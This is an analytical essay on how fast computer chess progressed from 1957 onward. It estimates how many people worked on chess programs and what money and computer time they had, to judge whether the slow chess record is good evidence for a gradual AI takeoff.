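# The size of the computer chess effort and what it means for the evidence of gradual progress

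## What did computer chess achieve, and why does the size of the effort matter?

Computer chess means writing programs, and sometimes building special machines, to play chess. The mathematician Claude Shannon published an article on programming a computer for chess in 1950. Shortly afterwards, Alan Turing devised an algorithm that a person had to carry out by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. By 1957 Alex Bernstein had a program on an IBM 704 mainframe that could play a full game, as Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) recount in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. In 1997 IBM's machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. By 2021 the best program was ahead of the best human by as much as a grandmaster is ahead of a strong amateur.

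The improvement in computer chess between those dates is now used as evidence in a debate about AI takeoff, the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. Some people expect takeoff to last decades, and others expect it to be much faster. Chess is one of the few skills in which machines have already made this passage, with measurements along the way, and their progress was slow and fairly steady. It is unclear whether it was slow because such progress generally is, or because few people worked on computer chess and they had little money.

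### Elo ratings and chess engines

The measurements use a scale that Arpad Elo designed for human players. Only differences on it have meaning: the gap between two Elo ratings predicts the share of the points that the stronger player will take, with a draw worth half a point. In the usual form of the formula, a player with a lead of D points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 100 rating points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64. The stronger player should therefore score about 64 points in 100 games, for instance with 50 wins, 28 draws and 22 losses. The conversion table in the World Chess Federation's rating regulations, FIDE (2023), also gives 0.64 for this lead, and it gives 0.76 for a lead of 200. Players gain rating points when they score more than the formula predicts and lose them when they score less.

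A beginner has a rating of about 800 and an average club player about 1500. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan puts a master at 2200 and a grandmaster at 2500. He also lists eleven players in history with ratings above 2800, the highest being Magnus Carlsen's 2882.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo a year over four decades. Under the Elo formula, a 50-point lead gives an expected score of 57%, so the best program of one year would have had a modest but reliable edge over the best of the year before. Over forty years, that adds up to 2000 points, enough to take a beginner to world-championship level. The progress looks even partly because it is measured in Elo. Grace points out that progress that is slowing on one measure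 is always accelerating on some other, so the same gain can look steady in Elo and explosive in the number of positions a program examines.

A chess engine, the program that chooses the moves, has three main parts. The first stores the position and generates the legal moves. The second, the evaluation, scores a position by counting perhaps 100 points for a pawn, 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, then adjusting for factors such as king safety. The third, the search, looks ahead through moves and replies and picks the move that leads to the best position the opponent cannot prevent.

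Each extra move a chess program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must search. If each side had ten possible moves, a search four moves deep (two by each side) would reach 10,000 positions, and a search six deep would reach a million. A faster computer can search deeper in the same time, and the resulting gain in strength is hardware progress. Software progress is the gain from running a better program on the same computer. Much of it has come from skipping moves that are unlikely to matter. A real position offers 30 to 40 moves. By Regan's account, one classic method of cutting off useless lines effectively reduces that to about six at each step, and later shortcuts bring it below two. Over ten steps, going from six moves to two cuts the number of positions from about 60 million to about a thousand. The shortcuts can miss moves that matter, but on balance they make programs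 stronger. Grace estimated that hardware accounts for roughly half of all progress, though the estimates are very noisy.

### The climb from beginner to champion

The record is weakest at its start. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI for which Grace also writes, reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that chess programs entered the human range in 1957, with a rating of about 800. That number comes from a chart in *Robot* (1998), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source.

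In 1967, MacHack VI, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, became the first program to enter a human tournament. Sources disagree about its rating, even though it played real tournament games. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* gives 1400, the level of a good high-school player. Bill Wall's *MacHack Attack*, citing the magazine Chess Life, gives 1239 after a first tournament of one draw and four losses. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, gives around 1500 for an early version. Some of the spread may be real improvement between events, but the gap of about 260 points for this one program equals about five years of progress at Grace's rate.

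The evidence is firmer from the 1980s on. Regan reports that Belle and Cray Blitz earned the first provisional ratings above 2200 early in that decade, and that HiTech passed 2400 in 1988. Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, then became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in regulation play and reached a rating of 2552. The date when computers passed the best human depends on the criterion. The popular choice is 1997, when Deep Blue defeated Kasparov. AI Impacts objects that winning one match does not show a higher rating, and prefers 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. On that criterion, computers took 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, instead of 40.

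Several people have estimated how fast chess machines improved. In *Computer Chess*, a 1990s article for Dr. Dobb's, L. Stephen Coles drew one line through the machines' ratings, which rose 40 points a year, and another through the best humans' ratings, which rose two points a year. Coles found that the lines would cross in 1997.

| Source | Period | Elo per year | Ratings used |
|---|---|---|---|
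| Dr. Dobb's | 1960 to early 1990s | about 40 | chart of well-known programs |
| Grace | four decades to 2013 | about 50 | several lists and compilations |
| Grace | 1985–2007 | 50 | Swedish rating list |
| Prost | mid-1960s to 2011 | about 37, from the end points | compilation by Luke Muehlhauser |
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 37.6 | games against humans to 2006, computer championships after |

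The difference between 37 and 50 points a year adds up to about 500 points over forty years, which is not trivial, but every row describes a climb that took decades. The rows are also less independent than they look, because Muehlhauser's compilation, which Grace also reproduces, took many of its early ratings from Moravec's book and its later ones from the Swedish list. Thompson and colleagues assembled their own history from match records, and it is the best cross-check on the rest.

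Regan checked the early ratings another way, by having a strong modern engine judge the moves the old machines actually played and working out what rating that quality of play deserved. He estimated 2120 ± 490 for Chess 4.7 in 1978 and 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue in 1997, and concludes that the early estimates were "basically right". A margin of 490 points is equal to ten years of progress, so the method cannot fix any single date, but it does make it unlikely that the whole slope is an artefact of bad early ratings.

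The Swedish list is the best evidence that progress was even, which is a separate question from how fast it was. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played engines against each other on standard hardware, thousands of games in all, and published the ratings. The top rating at year-end rose from 1631 in 1984 to 3502 in 2018. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched this series for discontinuities, meaning jumps worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, and found none of ten years or more. That is a high threshold, because at 50 points a year a ten-year jump is 500 points, and a program that made one would score about 95% against the previous leader. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth four years, and part of it came from a change of test computer.

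The list is a limited guide to what well-funded efforts achieved, because its leaders were home chess machines and, later, programs on ordinary personal computers. When a 1631-rated home machine topped it in 1984, Belle had already passed 2200 elsewhere. According to a caption to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of sample computer chess systems and their equivalent ratings over time* (2005), microcomputers caught up with expensive special-purpose machines in the late 1990s. Until then, the list tracked what buyers could get for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, and a leap by a well-funded laboratory would not have appeared on it.

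### From chess to AI in general

In *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, Grace (2015) uses the chess record as evidence against the common view that AI would get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's very quickly because human brains differ little in size. Machines spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed Kasparov, so the range of human skill in chess was wide. Go looked similar, though programs had not yet passed the best humans when she wrote, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human skill.

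If AI usually crosses the human range slowly in narrow skills, then a more general system that combines many such skills, which mature at different times, should not cross it much faster overall. Grace added that she saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster than narrow ones.

She also listed ways chess could be misleading. Board games are similar enough that all of them could be exceptions. Faster hardware may have driven progress in chess, while general AI might depend on better algorithms or more training data. Chess programs may also make poor use of extra computing power. They gain 30 to 60 Elo from each doubling of hardware, while a very rough calculation from brain size and intelligence suggested about 300 Elo for each doubling of a human brain. These reasons all concern the task or the method, and her list does not include the number of people who worked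 on chess programs.

### The objection from effort

The idea that progress in computer chess should be judged against the size of the effort is older than the record itself. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, forecast that a computer would beat the world's best player within ten years. Coles asked him about the forecast in the 1960s and describes the exchange in Dr. Dobb's. Simon seemed embarrassed but stood by it, because he had assumed that many more AI researchers would take up chess. They had not, so he thought the ten years' worth of intellectual work was still to be done. This is a rather convenient defence of a failed prediction, but a count of researchers could support or undermine it.

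Grace came near the same point from the other side in 2013. Mature AI would have enormous economic value, she wrote, and would probably attract investment to match, so past rates of improvement are not necessarily a strong guide to what happens afterwards. Applied to chess and set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. The effort that went into chess programs was small.
2. It stayed roughly constant over the decades of the climb.
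3. Progress depended on effort: more people, money or computing would have brought it sooner.
4. So slow progress in chess is poor evidence about fields where effort surges.

We can check whether the effort was small and flat by counting the people who worked on computer chess and the money and computer time it received. Whether progress depended on effort is harder to establish, and three questions bear on it. How much of the progress came from faster computers, which the chess programmers mostly owed to other people's work? What happened when a project got far more resources? How strongly does progress respond to effort, in chess and elsewhere? Even if all three premises hold, we still need to ask what we can learn from chess about fields where investment surges, because a surge might make progress faster but just as smooth.

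Effort would be a confound, meaning a factor that could explain a pattern otherwise credited to something else. Grace attributes the forty years that chess programs took to cross the human range to the width of that range. On the rival account, the range is not especially wide, and a larger workforce would have crossed it in ten or fifteen years. If effort never changed, both accounts predict the same chart, so more careful ratings could not show which is right.

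The objection therefore depends more on the effort having been constant than on its having been small. Suppose the field was tiny in 1960 and twenty times larger by 1990, while ratings kept rising at 40 or 50 points a year. Defenders of the chess evidence could then point out that effort had surged without any visible acceleration in progress. Critics could reply that each further 50 points had become harder to find, and that the extra people were only just enough to keep ratings rising at the same rate. Either way, the record would contain some information about the effect of more effort, whereas under flat effort it contains almost none. Small size matters too, because a field of a few dozen people can grow a hundredfold, and the bigger the possible surge, the further any forecast has to reach beyond the chess experience.

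### Why nobody simply looked up the effort

The hours of work that went into chess programs, unlike the programs' ratings, are not public. Grace says that inputs are generally harder to measure than outputs, and most of her data are about outputs. Even when a chess program has a single author, she notes, it is unclear how much of that person's time went into it and how much of the insight came from a wider community. She therefore assumes that the number of people working on a problem, and the amount of work done outside the visible group, probably stay "roughly stable over short spans of years". If so, a sudden jump in performance must have some other cause.

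The assumption of constant effort is reasonable for interpreting jumps, which is how Grace used it, because a workforce seldom doubles between one rating list and the next. It is less safe over the whole rise in ratings, because slow growth compounds. If effort grows by 5% a year, it is 16% larger after three years, which someone looking for a jump can ignore, but after forty years it is seven times its original size. At 10% a year, it is 33% larger after three years and forty-five times its original size after forty. Growth too gradual to notice over a few years could therefore make the assumption badly wrong over the whole period, and so could a steady decline.

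Thompson and colleagues make a similar assumption over a longer period. In their model of progress in chess and four other fields, they assume that labour changed little compared with computing power. The only supporting figure they give is the staff of the American weather and ocean agency, which fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. They give no count of chess programmers.

Computing seems the part of the effort least likely to have stayed constant. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the computing power chess programs used in play grew by 38% a year, a hundred-millionfold since 1957. Moravec writes in *AI's Sudden Boil* that the computing power available to individual AI programs hardly changed from 1960 to 1990, and that chess was the major visible exception because computer companies, attracted by its prestige, lent their most powerful machines. The growth estimate covers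 only computing used in play, not computing used to develop and test programs, and because prices fell, using more computing may not have required more spending. Still, the growth means that "effort" can't be treated as a single quantity that either stayed flat or didn't.

The kind of people doing the work also changed. The early programs came from mainframe users and university laboratories. In 1977 Fidelity Electronics released the first chess computer for consumers, and other companies followed. By the 2010s one person could develop a leading engine alone, as Robert Houdart did with Houdini. He told an interviewer that two decades earlier a programmer had to invent every part of an engine, whereas now the techniques were on the internet. He credited two open-source engines with much of Houdini's strength, so counting Houdini as the work of one programmer leaves out everyone who wrote those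 engines.

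## How many people worked on computer chess?

Tournament lists allow a rough estimate of how many people worked on computer chess. In 1967 perhaps 12 to 30 people were writing serious chess programs. By 1986 there were roughly 50 to 110, and by 2005 probably between 100 and 300. Most of them had another job or a degree to finish, so their work was equivalent to that of only 2 to 12 full-time people in 1967 and 16 to 65 in 1986. On these estimates, the effort was small throughout, as the objection requires, but it grew over time.

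### Tournament entries

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, hosted the first major tournament for chess programs in New York in 1970. Newborn (2020), in *Pitting Computers Against Each Other . . . in Chess*, writes that he and a colleague assembled six programs for it, with eleven authors in total. The tournament then ran almost every year until 1994. The *ACM North American Computer Chess Championship* page on Chessprogramming wiki, a reference site for chess programmers, gives the number of entries each time. Entries had risen to 12 by 1973 and then stayed between 9 and 16, apart from 22 in 1983, when the tournament doubled as the world championship. The last tournament had 10. If entries were a good measure of how many people worked on computer chess, that number doubled in three years and then changed little for two decades.

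The numbers are somewhat different for the world championship, which began in 1974 and took place every three years until 1995. Schaeffer's *CHESS*, a set of slides for the event's fiftieth anniversary, reproduces the entry lists with the authors' names. The table below counts each person once per year, even if two teams listed them, and a plus sign means that at least one team added "et al."

| Year | Programs | Named authors | Authors per program |
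|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 12 | 29 | 2.4 |
| 1977 | 16 | 35 | 2.2 |
| 1980 | 18 | 36 | 2.0 |
| 1983 | 22 | 46 | 2.1 |
| 1986 | 23 | 40+ | 1.7 |
| 1989 | 24 | 48+ | 2.0 |
| 1992 | 22 | 29 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 24 | 42+ | 1.8 |
| 1999 | 30 | winners only | – |
| 2002 | 18 | winners only | – |
| 2005 | 12 | winners only | – |
| 2008 | 9 | winners only | – |

The number of named authors rose by about two-thirds between 1974 and 1989, or a little over 3% a year. It dropped in 1992 mostly because of which programs happened to enter. Schaeffer notes that Deep Thought, Cray Blitz and Bebe were absent. All three had played in the ACM tournament the year before, and they had about ten authors between them. With them, the 1992 figure would have been about 39.

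Across the eight championships from 1974 to 1995, the lists contain about 160 different names. On average each person appeared less than twice, though a few, such as Newborn and the British programmer Don Beal, kept returning for decades. In 1995 half of the authors were new to the event. So the total number of people who wrote competitive chess programs was three or four times the number in any one year, and the field must have lost much of what they learned when they left, unless they published it.

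### What the entry lists leave out

Mac Hack, the strongest program of 1970, did not take part in the first tournament. Any later list of entrants may have similar gaps, because entering took time and money that had little to do with how much work went into a program. Some teams saved money by leaving the computer at home, though somebody still had to travel. In 1970 only one of the six teams brought its machine to the hall, and in 1974 the Soviet team received its program's moves from Moscow. *ICCA issues* (Beal 1997), a message Beal posted as treasurer of the International Computer Chess Association, explains that the association asked sponsors to cover the expenses of as many non-commercial entrants as they were willing to support, while commercial entrants paid a fee. The number of entries therefore depended partly on how much sponsors would pay.

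A list of the programs at one tournament can miss others that were active the same year. The page *ACM ComputerChessWall* lists the programs at the ACM events. Four of those that played in Seattle in 1977 had not been at the world championship in Toronto that summer, which brings the year's total from 16 to 20. In 1986 the ACM event added eight programs, including Belle and ChipTest, the forerunner of Deep Thought, to the 23 at the world championship. In 1989 it added none. About 40 different programs played in the ACM tournament in the 1970s, although it never had more than 12 at once.

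Counting the listed authors can understate or overstate how many people worked on a program. The entry list names four people for Kaissa, the Soviet program that won in 1974, but Schaeffer's slides also show Alexander Bitman, a chess master and the team's only chess expert, and A. Jivotovsky. The American program CHAOS listed the same six people in 1974 and 1977, and it seems unlikely that all six were equally active for three years.

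After 1999 the entry lists become useless as a measure of the field. The number of programs entered fell from 30 to 9 in nine years, while writing a chess engine was becoming easier and more popular. The event had become almost annual, so there was less reason to attend any particular one. Chessprogramming wiki's *World Computer Chess Championship* links to a 2008 forum discussion in which a programmer asked others why they weren't entering, and a 2014 one about why strong engines weren't being entered. A late decision to limit the hardware in 2009 caused further argument. By 2017 the organisers had dropped the entry fee and were offering each of four contestants 1,000 euros for expenses.

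### Members, papers and rating lists

The association's membership could in principle provide a better count of the wider community. People who had written their own chess programs founded it in 1977 to organise tournaments and exchange news. It broadened its scope in 2002 and became the International Computer Games Association (ICGA). Beal's account of its finances has no membership figure. The ICGA treasurer's report for 2023 shows 62 subscriptions, but that is too late to be much help in estimating numbers during the climb. Membership also measures interest rather than work. One man who replied to Beal described himself as a happy and quiet member since the early 1980s.

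Publications include researchers who never entered a tournament. The association's newsletter ran to 45 pages in 1978, and dblp's *Journal of the International Computer Games Association, Volume 1*, an entry in an online computer science bibliography, lists five items for that year by three named authors. The newsletter later became a quarterly journal. Its first issue of 1985 had ten items and nine named authors, according to dblp's *Journal of the International Computer Games Association, Volume 8*. The first five items of 1989 in dblp's *Journal of the International Computer Games Association, Volume 12* have ten authors. Most of the increase from three names in a year to nine in an issue probably reflects the change from a newsletter to a journal.

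The journal is more useful for checking how many people the tournaments missed. The two samples from 1985 and 1989 contain 17 different authors. Eight of them had entered a program in a world championship by 1989, if the Nelson who wrote about Cray Blitz is the Nelson who worked on it. That would suggest that the tournament lists include about half of the active people, so the true number was about twice as high. The sample is tiny, and the two groups aren't independent. The people who ran the association both competed and wrote for its journal, which makes the number of people missed look smaller than it was. But several of the other nine authors wrote news, tournament reports or articles on ratings and may not have been programming at all, which would have the opposite effect. Doubling the entry count seems a reasonable high estimate for the 1980s.

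A count of papers may also miss commercial work, because firms selling chess programs had good reason to keep their methods secret. The historian Nathan Ensmenger gives the only totals for the whole field in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011): hundreds of academic papers and thousands of working chess programs. Hundreds of papers over the sixty years since Shannon's article works out to about 3 to 15 a year.

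The public rating lists are the best source for the 2000s. Volunteers tested engines on their own computers, so authors no longer had to travel to take part. The number of entries on a list differs from the number of authors, though, because one engine can appear several times. Grace compares versions 1.1 and 4.1 of the engine Rybka on one such list, and the lists also separate versions by processor count and operating system. One author could easily have a dozen entries, and engines kept private would not appear at all.

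Ensmenger's "thousands" of programs gives a rough check on the number of engines under development. If 3,000 programs appeared over sixty years and each was worked on for five years, then about 250 were in progress at any one time, on average. Many of the 3,000 must have been student exercises, which lowers the figure, but most probably came late in the period, which raises it for the 2000s. A range of 100 to 300 active engines in 2005 is therefore only an assumption.

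Members of the computer chess community thought of it as small. In *How many people are interested in computer chess?*, a forum discussion from 2006 or later, the opening poster, Silvian, used forum membership to estimate that at most 3,000 people in the world were interested in the subject. Another poster, jdart, whose profile links to the website of the engine Arasan, replied that many people used chess programs but only a "relatively small community" developed or tested them.

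### Researchers, hobbyists and professionals

The eleven programmers in the 1970 tournament came mostly from universities and large laboratories. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. David Slate, Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen, whose program won, were students at Northwestern University. Three of the others worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Franklin Ceruti and Rolf Smith were captains in the US Air Force who had developed their program at Texas A&M University. They all had access to a mainframe, and lack of access kept nearly everyone else out of computer chess in 1970.

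Most of them did not work on chess as their job. ChessBase describes Tony Marsland, one of the Bell Labs entrants, as tinkering with his program in his spare time. Ken Thompson, who developed Belle with Joe Condon, is better known for creating the Unix operating system. Schaeffer lists Thompson's other work in *(Game-)tree searcher search* and finds it amazing that he had any time for chess. Newborn was a professor who also wrote books on computer chess and organised the tournaments. The academics may have been freer to count chess as research, but they also had students to teach.

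Microcomputers allowed people without institutional support to work on computer chess. In March 1978, a microcomputer tournament in San Jose drew entries ranging from an $85 "homemade metal box" to a machine costing about $6,000, according to a contemporary report reproduced by schaakcomputers.nl. Only three of the machines were commercial products. A married couple, Dan and Kathe Spracklen, had written the winning program, Sargon, for a small home computer.

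Within two years the Spracklens were writing programs for Fidelity Electronics. David Kittinger also moved to commercial work, entering his own program, MyChess, in 1979 and a program for the manufacturer Novag in 1983. Manufacturers wanted to advertise tournament victories, and Beal recalls "fierce arguments" between commercial participants when titles and sales were at stake. Yet even the commercial side depended on very few programmers. All twelve world microcomputer championships from 1980 to 1993 went to programs by four people: the Spracklens, their Fidelity colleague Ron Nelson, and Richard Lang, who won nine titles in a row.

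In the 1990s the personal computer replaced the dedicated chess machine. Of the 24 programs at the 1995 world championship, 16 ran on Pentium PCs, the kind of computer people had at home. By then hobbyists and professionals had become harder to tell apart. The association treated companies that sold chess programs as commercial, but an individual could count as an amateur if chess sales brought in less than a quarter of their income. Beal describes a dispute with Chris Whittington, the owner of a software company, who argued unsuccessfully that this rule made him an amateur.

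### Converting people to full-time equivalents

A rough estimate needs only the number of programs under development, the number of authors per program, and the share of a normal working week those authors spent on the work. The low estimate counts the programs known from tournaments or other records. The high estimate adds unrecorded programs and assumes that authors spent more of their week on the work.

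At least four chess programs existed in 1967: Mac Hack, Marsland's program, one by a group at a Moscow physics institute, and one by Alan Kotok and other MIT students, which the Moscow program had just beaten in a match. Newborn's six entries plus Mac Hack and the Soviet work make eight by 1970, so ten is a generous upper figure for 1967. The estimate assumes three authors per program because the teams known from that period were fairly large.

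For 1977 and 1986, the low figure is the number of different programs at the two main tournaments, and the high figure is twice that, in line with the check against the journal. For 1995, the high figure is three times the number of entries. The multiple is larger because cheap PCs had made it easier to write an engine and because the championship was in Hong Kong, where even MChess, the winner of that year's microcomputer title, did not play.

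The assumptions about working time have the least evidence behind them. The estimate assumes that researchers and hobbyists worked 20% to 40% of a full week until 1995, and that professionals worked 50% to 100%. It assumes there were no professionals in 1967 and 1977. In 1986 and 1995 it assumes they made up a third of authors, which gives an average of 30% to 60% for those years. By 2005 most authors worked alone in the evenings. The estimate for that year assumes that one author in ten was a professional and that the rest worked 5% to 20% of a full week (two to eight hours), which lowers the average to between about 10% and 28%.

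| Year | Programs | Authors per program | People | Share of working time | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 4–10 | 3 | 12–30 | 20–40% | 2–12 |
| 1977 | 20–40 | 2 | 40–80 | 20–40% | 8–32 |
| 1986 | 31–62 | 1.75 | 54–109 | 30–60% | 16–65 |
| 1995 | 24–72 | 1.75 | 42–126 | 30–60% | 13–76 |
| 2005 | 100–300 | 1 | 100–300 | 10–28% | 10–84 |

The low figure for 1986, for instance, comes from 31 programs with an average of 1.75 authors each, or 54 people, each spending 30% of a working week on chess. That is equivalent to 16 full-time workers. The high figure for each year is four to eight times the low one. If each of these years is typical of its decade, the total for the five decades is between about 500 and 2,700 person-years.

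The estimate counts only people who wrote the programs. It leaves out testers, tournament organisers, people who sent in positions that an engine had misplayed, and the engineers who made the computers faster. It also leaves out spectators, whose interest was a poor guide to the size of the workforce. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) reports an overflow crowd at the Toronto championship, where the programs had 35 named authors.

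### Did shared code make each person more productive?

A full-time programmer in 2005 could probably achieve more than one in 1977, because much of the program already existed. The best evidence comes from Robert Houdart, who wrote Houdini. In an interview that Grace quotes, he credits two open-source engines, Stockfish for inspiring the way Houdini runs on several processors at once, and IPPOLIT for a whole range of search and evaluation techniques. He calls the programmers' wiki an awesome resource. Supporters around the world sent him positions that Houdini played badly, and some donated computers for testing.

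Programmers shared ideas long before the internet. Computer History Museum's *Middle Game* credits the quick progress of the 1970s to a community of researchers who developed and shared techniques, and Newborn remembers programmers meeting for coffee after the games to talk over the day. But according to Computer History Museum's *Shall We Play a Game?*, they typically worked independently between tournaments. The twenty teams in 1977 each had their own code for generating moves and searching positions, so they spent a good deal of their time solving the same problems. Published source code let newcomers start near the state of the art, and they could spend the time saved on something new.

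Grace doubts that the ratings show any such benefit. She argues that if open source had set off a burst of progress, the lists should show general improvement speeding up afterwards. Instead, she found steady progress for decades, a large jump in 2008 when Deep Rybka 3 arrived, and then nothing up to 2013.

The flat stretch after 2008 doesn't deserve much weight, because Grace herself points out problems with the lists in those years. One list dropped all the top engines by about 200 points at the same time in 2012, which can't reflect a real loss of strength. On the Swedish list, the top ratings went down about as often as up, even though the older programs still existed. Lists this erratic could easily fail to show a few years of ordinary progress.

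The other reason concerns the jump itself, which is the biggest gain in Grace's data. In 2011 the association banned Rybka's author, Vasik Rajlich, from its championships, accusing him of plagiarising two other programs, Crafty and Fruit, whose source code was public. If the accusation was right, the gain came partly from shared code, although without the permission that open source normally involves. This doesn't establish that sharing sped up the field. Rajlich clearly added a great deal, since Rybka was stronger than the engines it was accused of copying.

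Sharing may also have made people more productive without speeding up progress. Between 1995 and 2005 the average author probably spent less time on their program, and further gains may have become harder to find. Better tools could have offset both, so that ratings kept rising at the same pace. Houdart's testimony is good evidence that sharing saved him time, but nobody has measured how much stronger that time made his program. A full-time equivalent in 2005 should probably count for more than one in 1977, by an unknown factor.

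### Was the number of people constant?

The number of people working on chess programs grew as the programs improved. From 1967 to 1986, the low estimate of full-time equivalents rises about sevenfold and the high estimate about fivefold, both close to 10% a year. The ranges for different years overlap, but their estimates mostly share the same possible errors, so it makes more sense to compare low with low and high with high. Effort could have been flat over those two decades only if tournaments missed most of the activity in the 1960s and very little of it in the 1980s, which is hard to believe because so few computers were available in the 1960s.

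The objection that effort was constant is wrong about the first half of the record but roughly right about the years after 1986. From then to 2005, the low estimate of effort falls from 16 to 10 and the high one rises from 65 to 84, and we can't tell which is closer to the truth. The number of people working on computer chess did grow, perhaps two- or threefold, but most of the newcomers had only a few hours a week to spare.

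The teams at the frontier hardly grew. Six of the eight world championships up to 1995 had a clear top five, and those five teams had in total 18 named authors in 1977, 12 in 1980, 11 in 1983, at least 12 in 1989, 7 in 1992 and at least 15 in 1995. *Some history* (Seifriz, 1999) lists the members of every winning team at the ACM events from 1970 to 1994 except 1983, and each of those teams had between two and six members. One or two people built each of the world champions from 1999 to 2008. Deep Blue had exceptional resources, but its team was also small.

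If each leading team relied mostly on its own work, the relevant effort was some 10 to 20 people, mostly part-time, with no upward trend. But the wider community, which grew severalfold, is the better measure if the leaders drew heavily on techniques that others had worked out. The evidence of sharing in the 1970s and again in the 2000s favours the wider measure, though the commercial programmers of the 1980s and 1990s may have been more secretive.

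During one period in the chess record, the workforce grew several times over while ratings kept climbing at about the same pace. This should help separate the effect of effort from the effect of a wide range of human ability. But most of the growth came before 1986, when the ratings are least reliable. The Swedish list begins only in 1984, about when clear growth in the workforce ended.

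## How much money and computer time did it get?

Chess programmers received little money for their work, and until the 1980s most of them used computers that belonged to someone else. At normal rates, their working time and computer time would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million in 1967 and between $3 million and $16 million in 1986, in 2026 dollars. After that the cost levelled off or fell. Buyers of a single model of home chess machine spent far more, well over $100 million in today's money, though perhaps one cent of each dollar went to the people who made it play better.

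Few people involved kept accounts, so some of the figures below are documented, others are inferred from known prices and quantities, and several are unknown. Conversions to 2026 dollars use US consumer prices, by which $1 was worth about $10 in 1967, $5.50 in 1977, $3 in 1986, $2.20 in 1995 and $1.70 in 2005.

### Did governments pay for chess research?

*The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu et al., 1991) collects the contributions to a panel at a 1991 AI conference in Sydney on what chess could still offer the field. One panellist, David Wilkins of the research institute SRI International, thought it significant that chess had produced so many results given "the lack of funding for chess". He gave no figures, but the panellists' doubts about chess suggest why funders might have kept away. Jonathan Schaeffer complained that most work on chess programs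 was engineering and not science, because making a program 10% faster brought quicker rewards than long-term research. He doubted that the results justified the effort. Wilkins thought Go was a better subject for AI.

*A Checkered Past* (2019), an Oxford master's thesis on game-playing programs from 1945 to 1973, mainly in Britain, gives almost the opposite impression. According to its abstract, "Governments invested deeply in the scientists who worked on draughts and chess". The governments expected the games to lead to military innovations, and the scientists in turn advised military and government bodies.

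The two accounts concern different countries and decades. The thesis stops at 1973, when a critical report by Sir James Lighthill led to large cuts in British AI research. According to the thesis, a prominent part of Lighthill's case was that chess programs had not lived up to their promise. Wilkins was an American speaking eighteen years later.

They also concern different things, since the thesis is about money for scientists who worked on games, among much else, whereas Wilkins was talking about money for chess. Early American funding shows how large the difference between the two amounts could be. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, greatly increased the scale of AI research after 1962 and placed few conditions on it. Project MAC, a large MIT computing project, spent about a third of its $2.3 million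 annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That is roughly $770,000 a year, or $8 million in 2026 dollars.

Richard Greenblatt wrote Mac Hack at MIT in those years, so some of this money probably supported it. The true share is unknown, but if it was a tenth, chess would have received $77,000 a year from the Defense Department without anyone approving a chess grant. Later the agency moved towards applied research with military uses, which left less room for side projects, so Wilkins could be right about 1991 even if the thesis is right about the 1960s.

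Despite the lack of grants, computer chess had some corporate funding. Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the 1991 panellists, already worked for IBM, which was financing the successor to Deep Thought.

### Free time on mainframes

For a strong program in the 1970s, a large computer mattered more than a grant, and the leading teams used theirs for free. Northwestern University's program, Chess, began in 1968 when two undergraduates decided to make use of the university's new Control Data 6400 (Wall, 2020, *CHESS x.x Chess Program*). They did this in their spare time, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. David Cahlander, a consultant at Control Data, later supported the project. Chessprogramming wiki's *CDC Cyber* shows the program running on Control Data's 6600 in 1974, Cyber 175 in 1975 and Cyber 176 from 1976 to 1979.

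In April 1977 the Scottish master David Levy played the program from a terminal in Pittsburgh, connected by a special telephone circuit to the Cyber 176 at Control Data's headquarters in Minneapolis. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Chess match* (1977), called the machine the world's fastest computer. Control Data presumably thought such publicity was worth the machine time, and it got more when Sports Illustrated described the "beige-colored CYBER 176". The release also says that the program had recently played 16 games in three human tournaments. If each game took four hours, that comes to 64 hours, not counting any testing.

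The computer time used by Cray Blitz, the world champion of 1983 and 1986, is easier to estimate. Cray Research, the leading maker of supercomputers, gave the team time for tournaments from 1981 but could not do so for the 1992 world championship or the next American event. In *Unusual computer time request*, Hyatt (1993), the program's main author, then asked supercomputer users on an internet forum whether anyone had a suitable machine sitting idle. He said the team needed it from noon on a Sunday until 2 a.m. and for about six hours on each of the next three evenings, which comes to about 32 hours for one tournament.

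*How fast was the Cray?* (Friedel, 2016) puts the price of a Cray-1 at $8 million, and other accounts put the price of the machine that Cray Blitz used in 1982 at $10 million. The American atmospheric research centre, NCAR, got about 500 hours a month from each processor of its later Cray (*CRI Cray X-MP*). Over an assumed life of five years, that is 30,000 hours, so the purchase price alone comes to $270 to $330 an hour. Doubling this to allow for staff, power and repairs gives about $600. At that rate, a tournament would have cost $19,000, and the dozen or so that Cray supported between 1981 and 1991 would have cost about $230,000, or $700,000 in 2026 dollars.

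Cray probably gave up much less than $230,000. The organisers in 1983 held games in the evenings and on Sundays so that computers would be available, according to the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, where Hyatt's teammate Harry Nelson worked. But the $230,000 covers only play. Nelson also had a copy of the program run on the laboratory's computers, so American taxpayers paid for some of Cray Blitz's computer time too.

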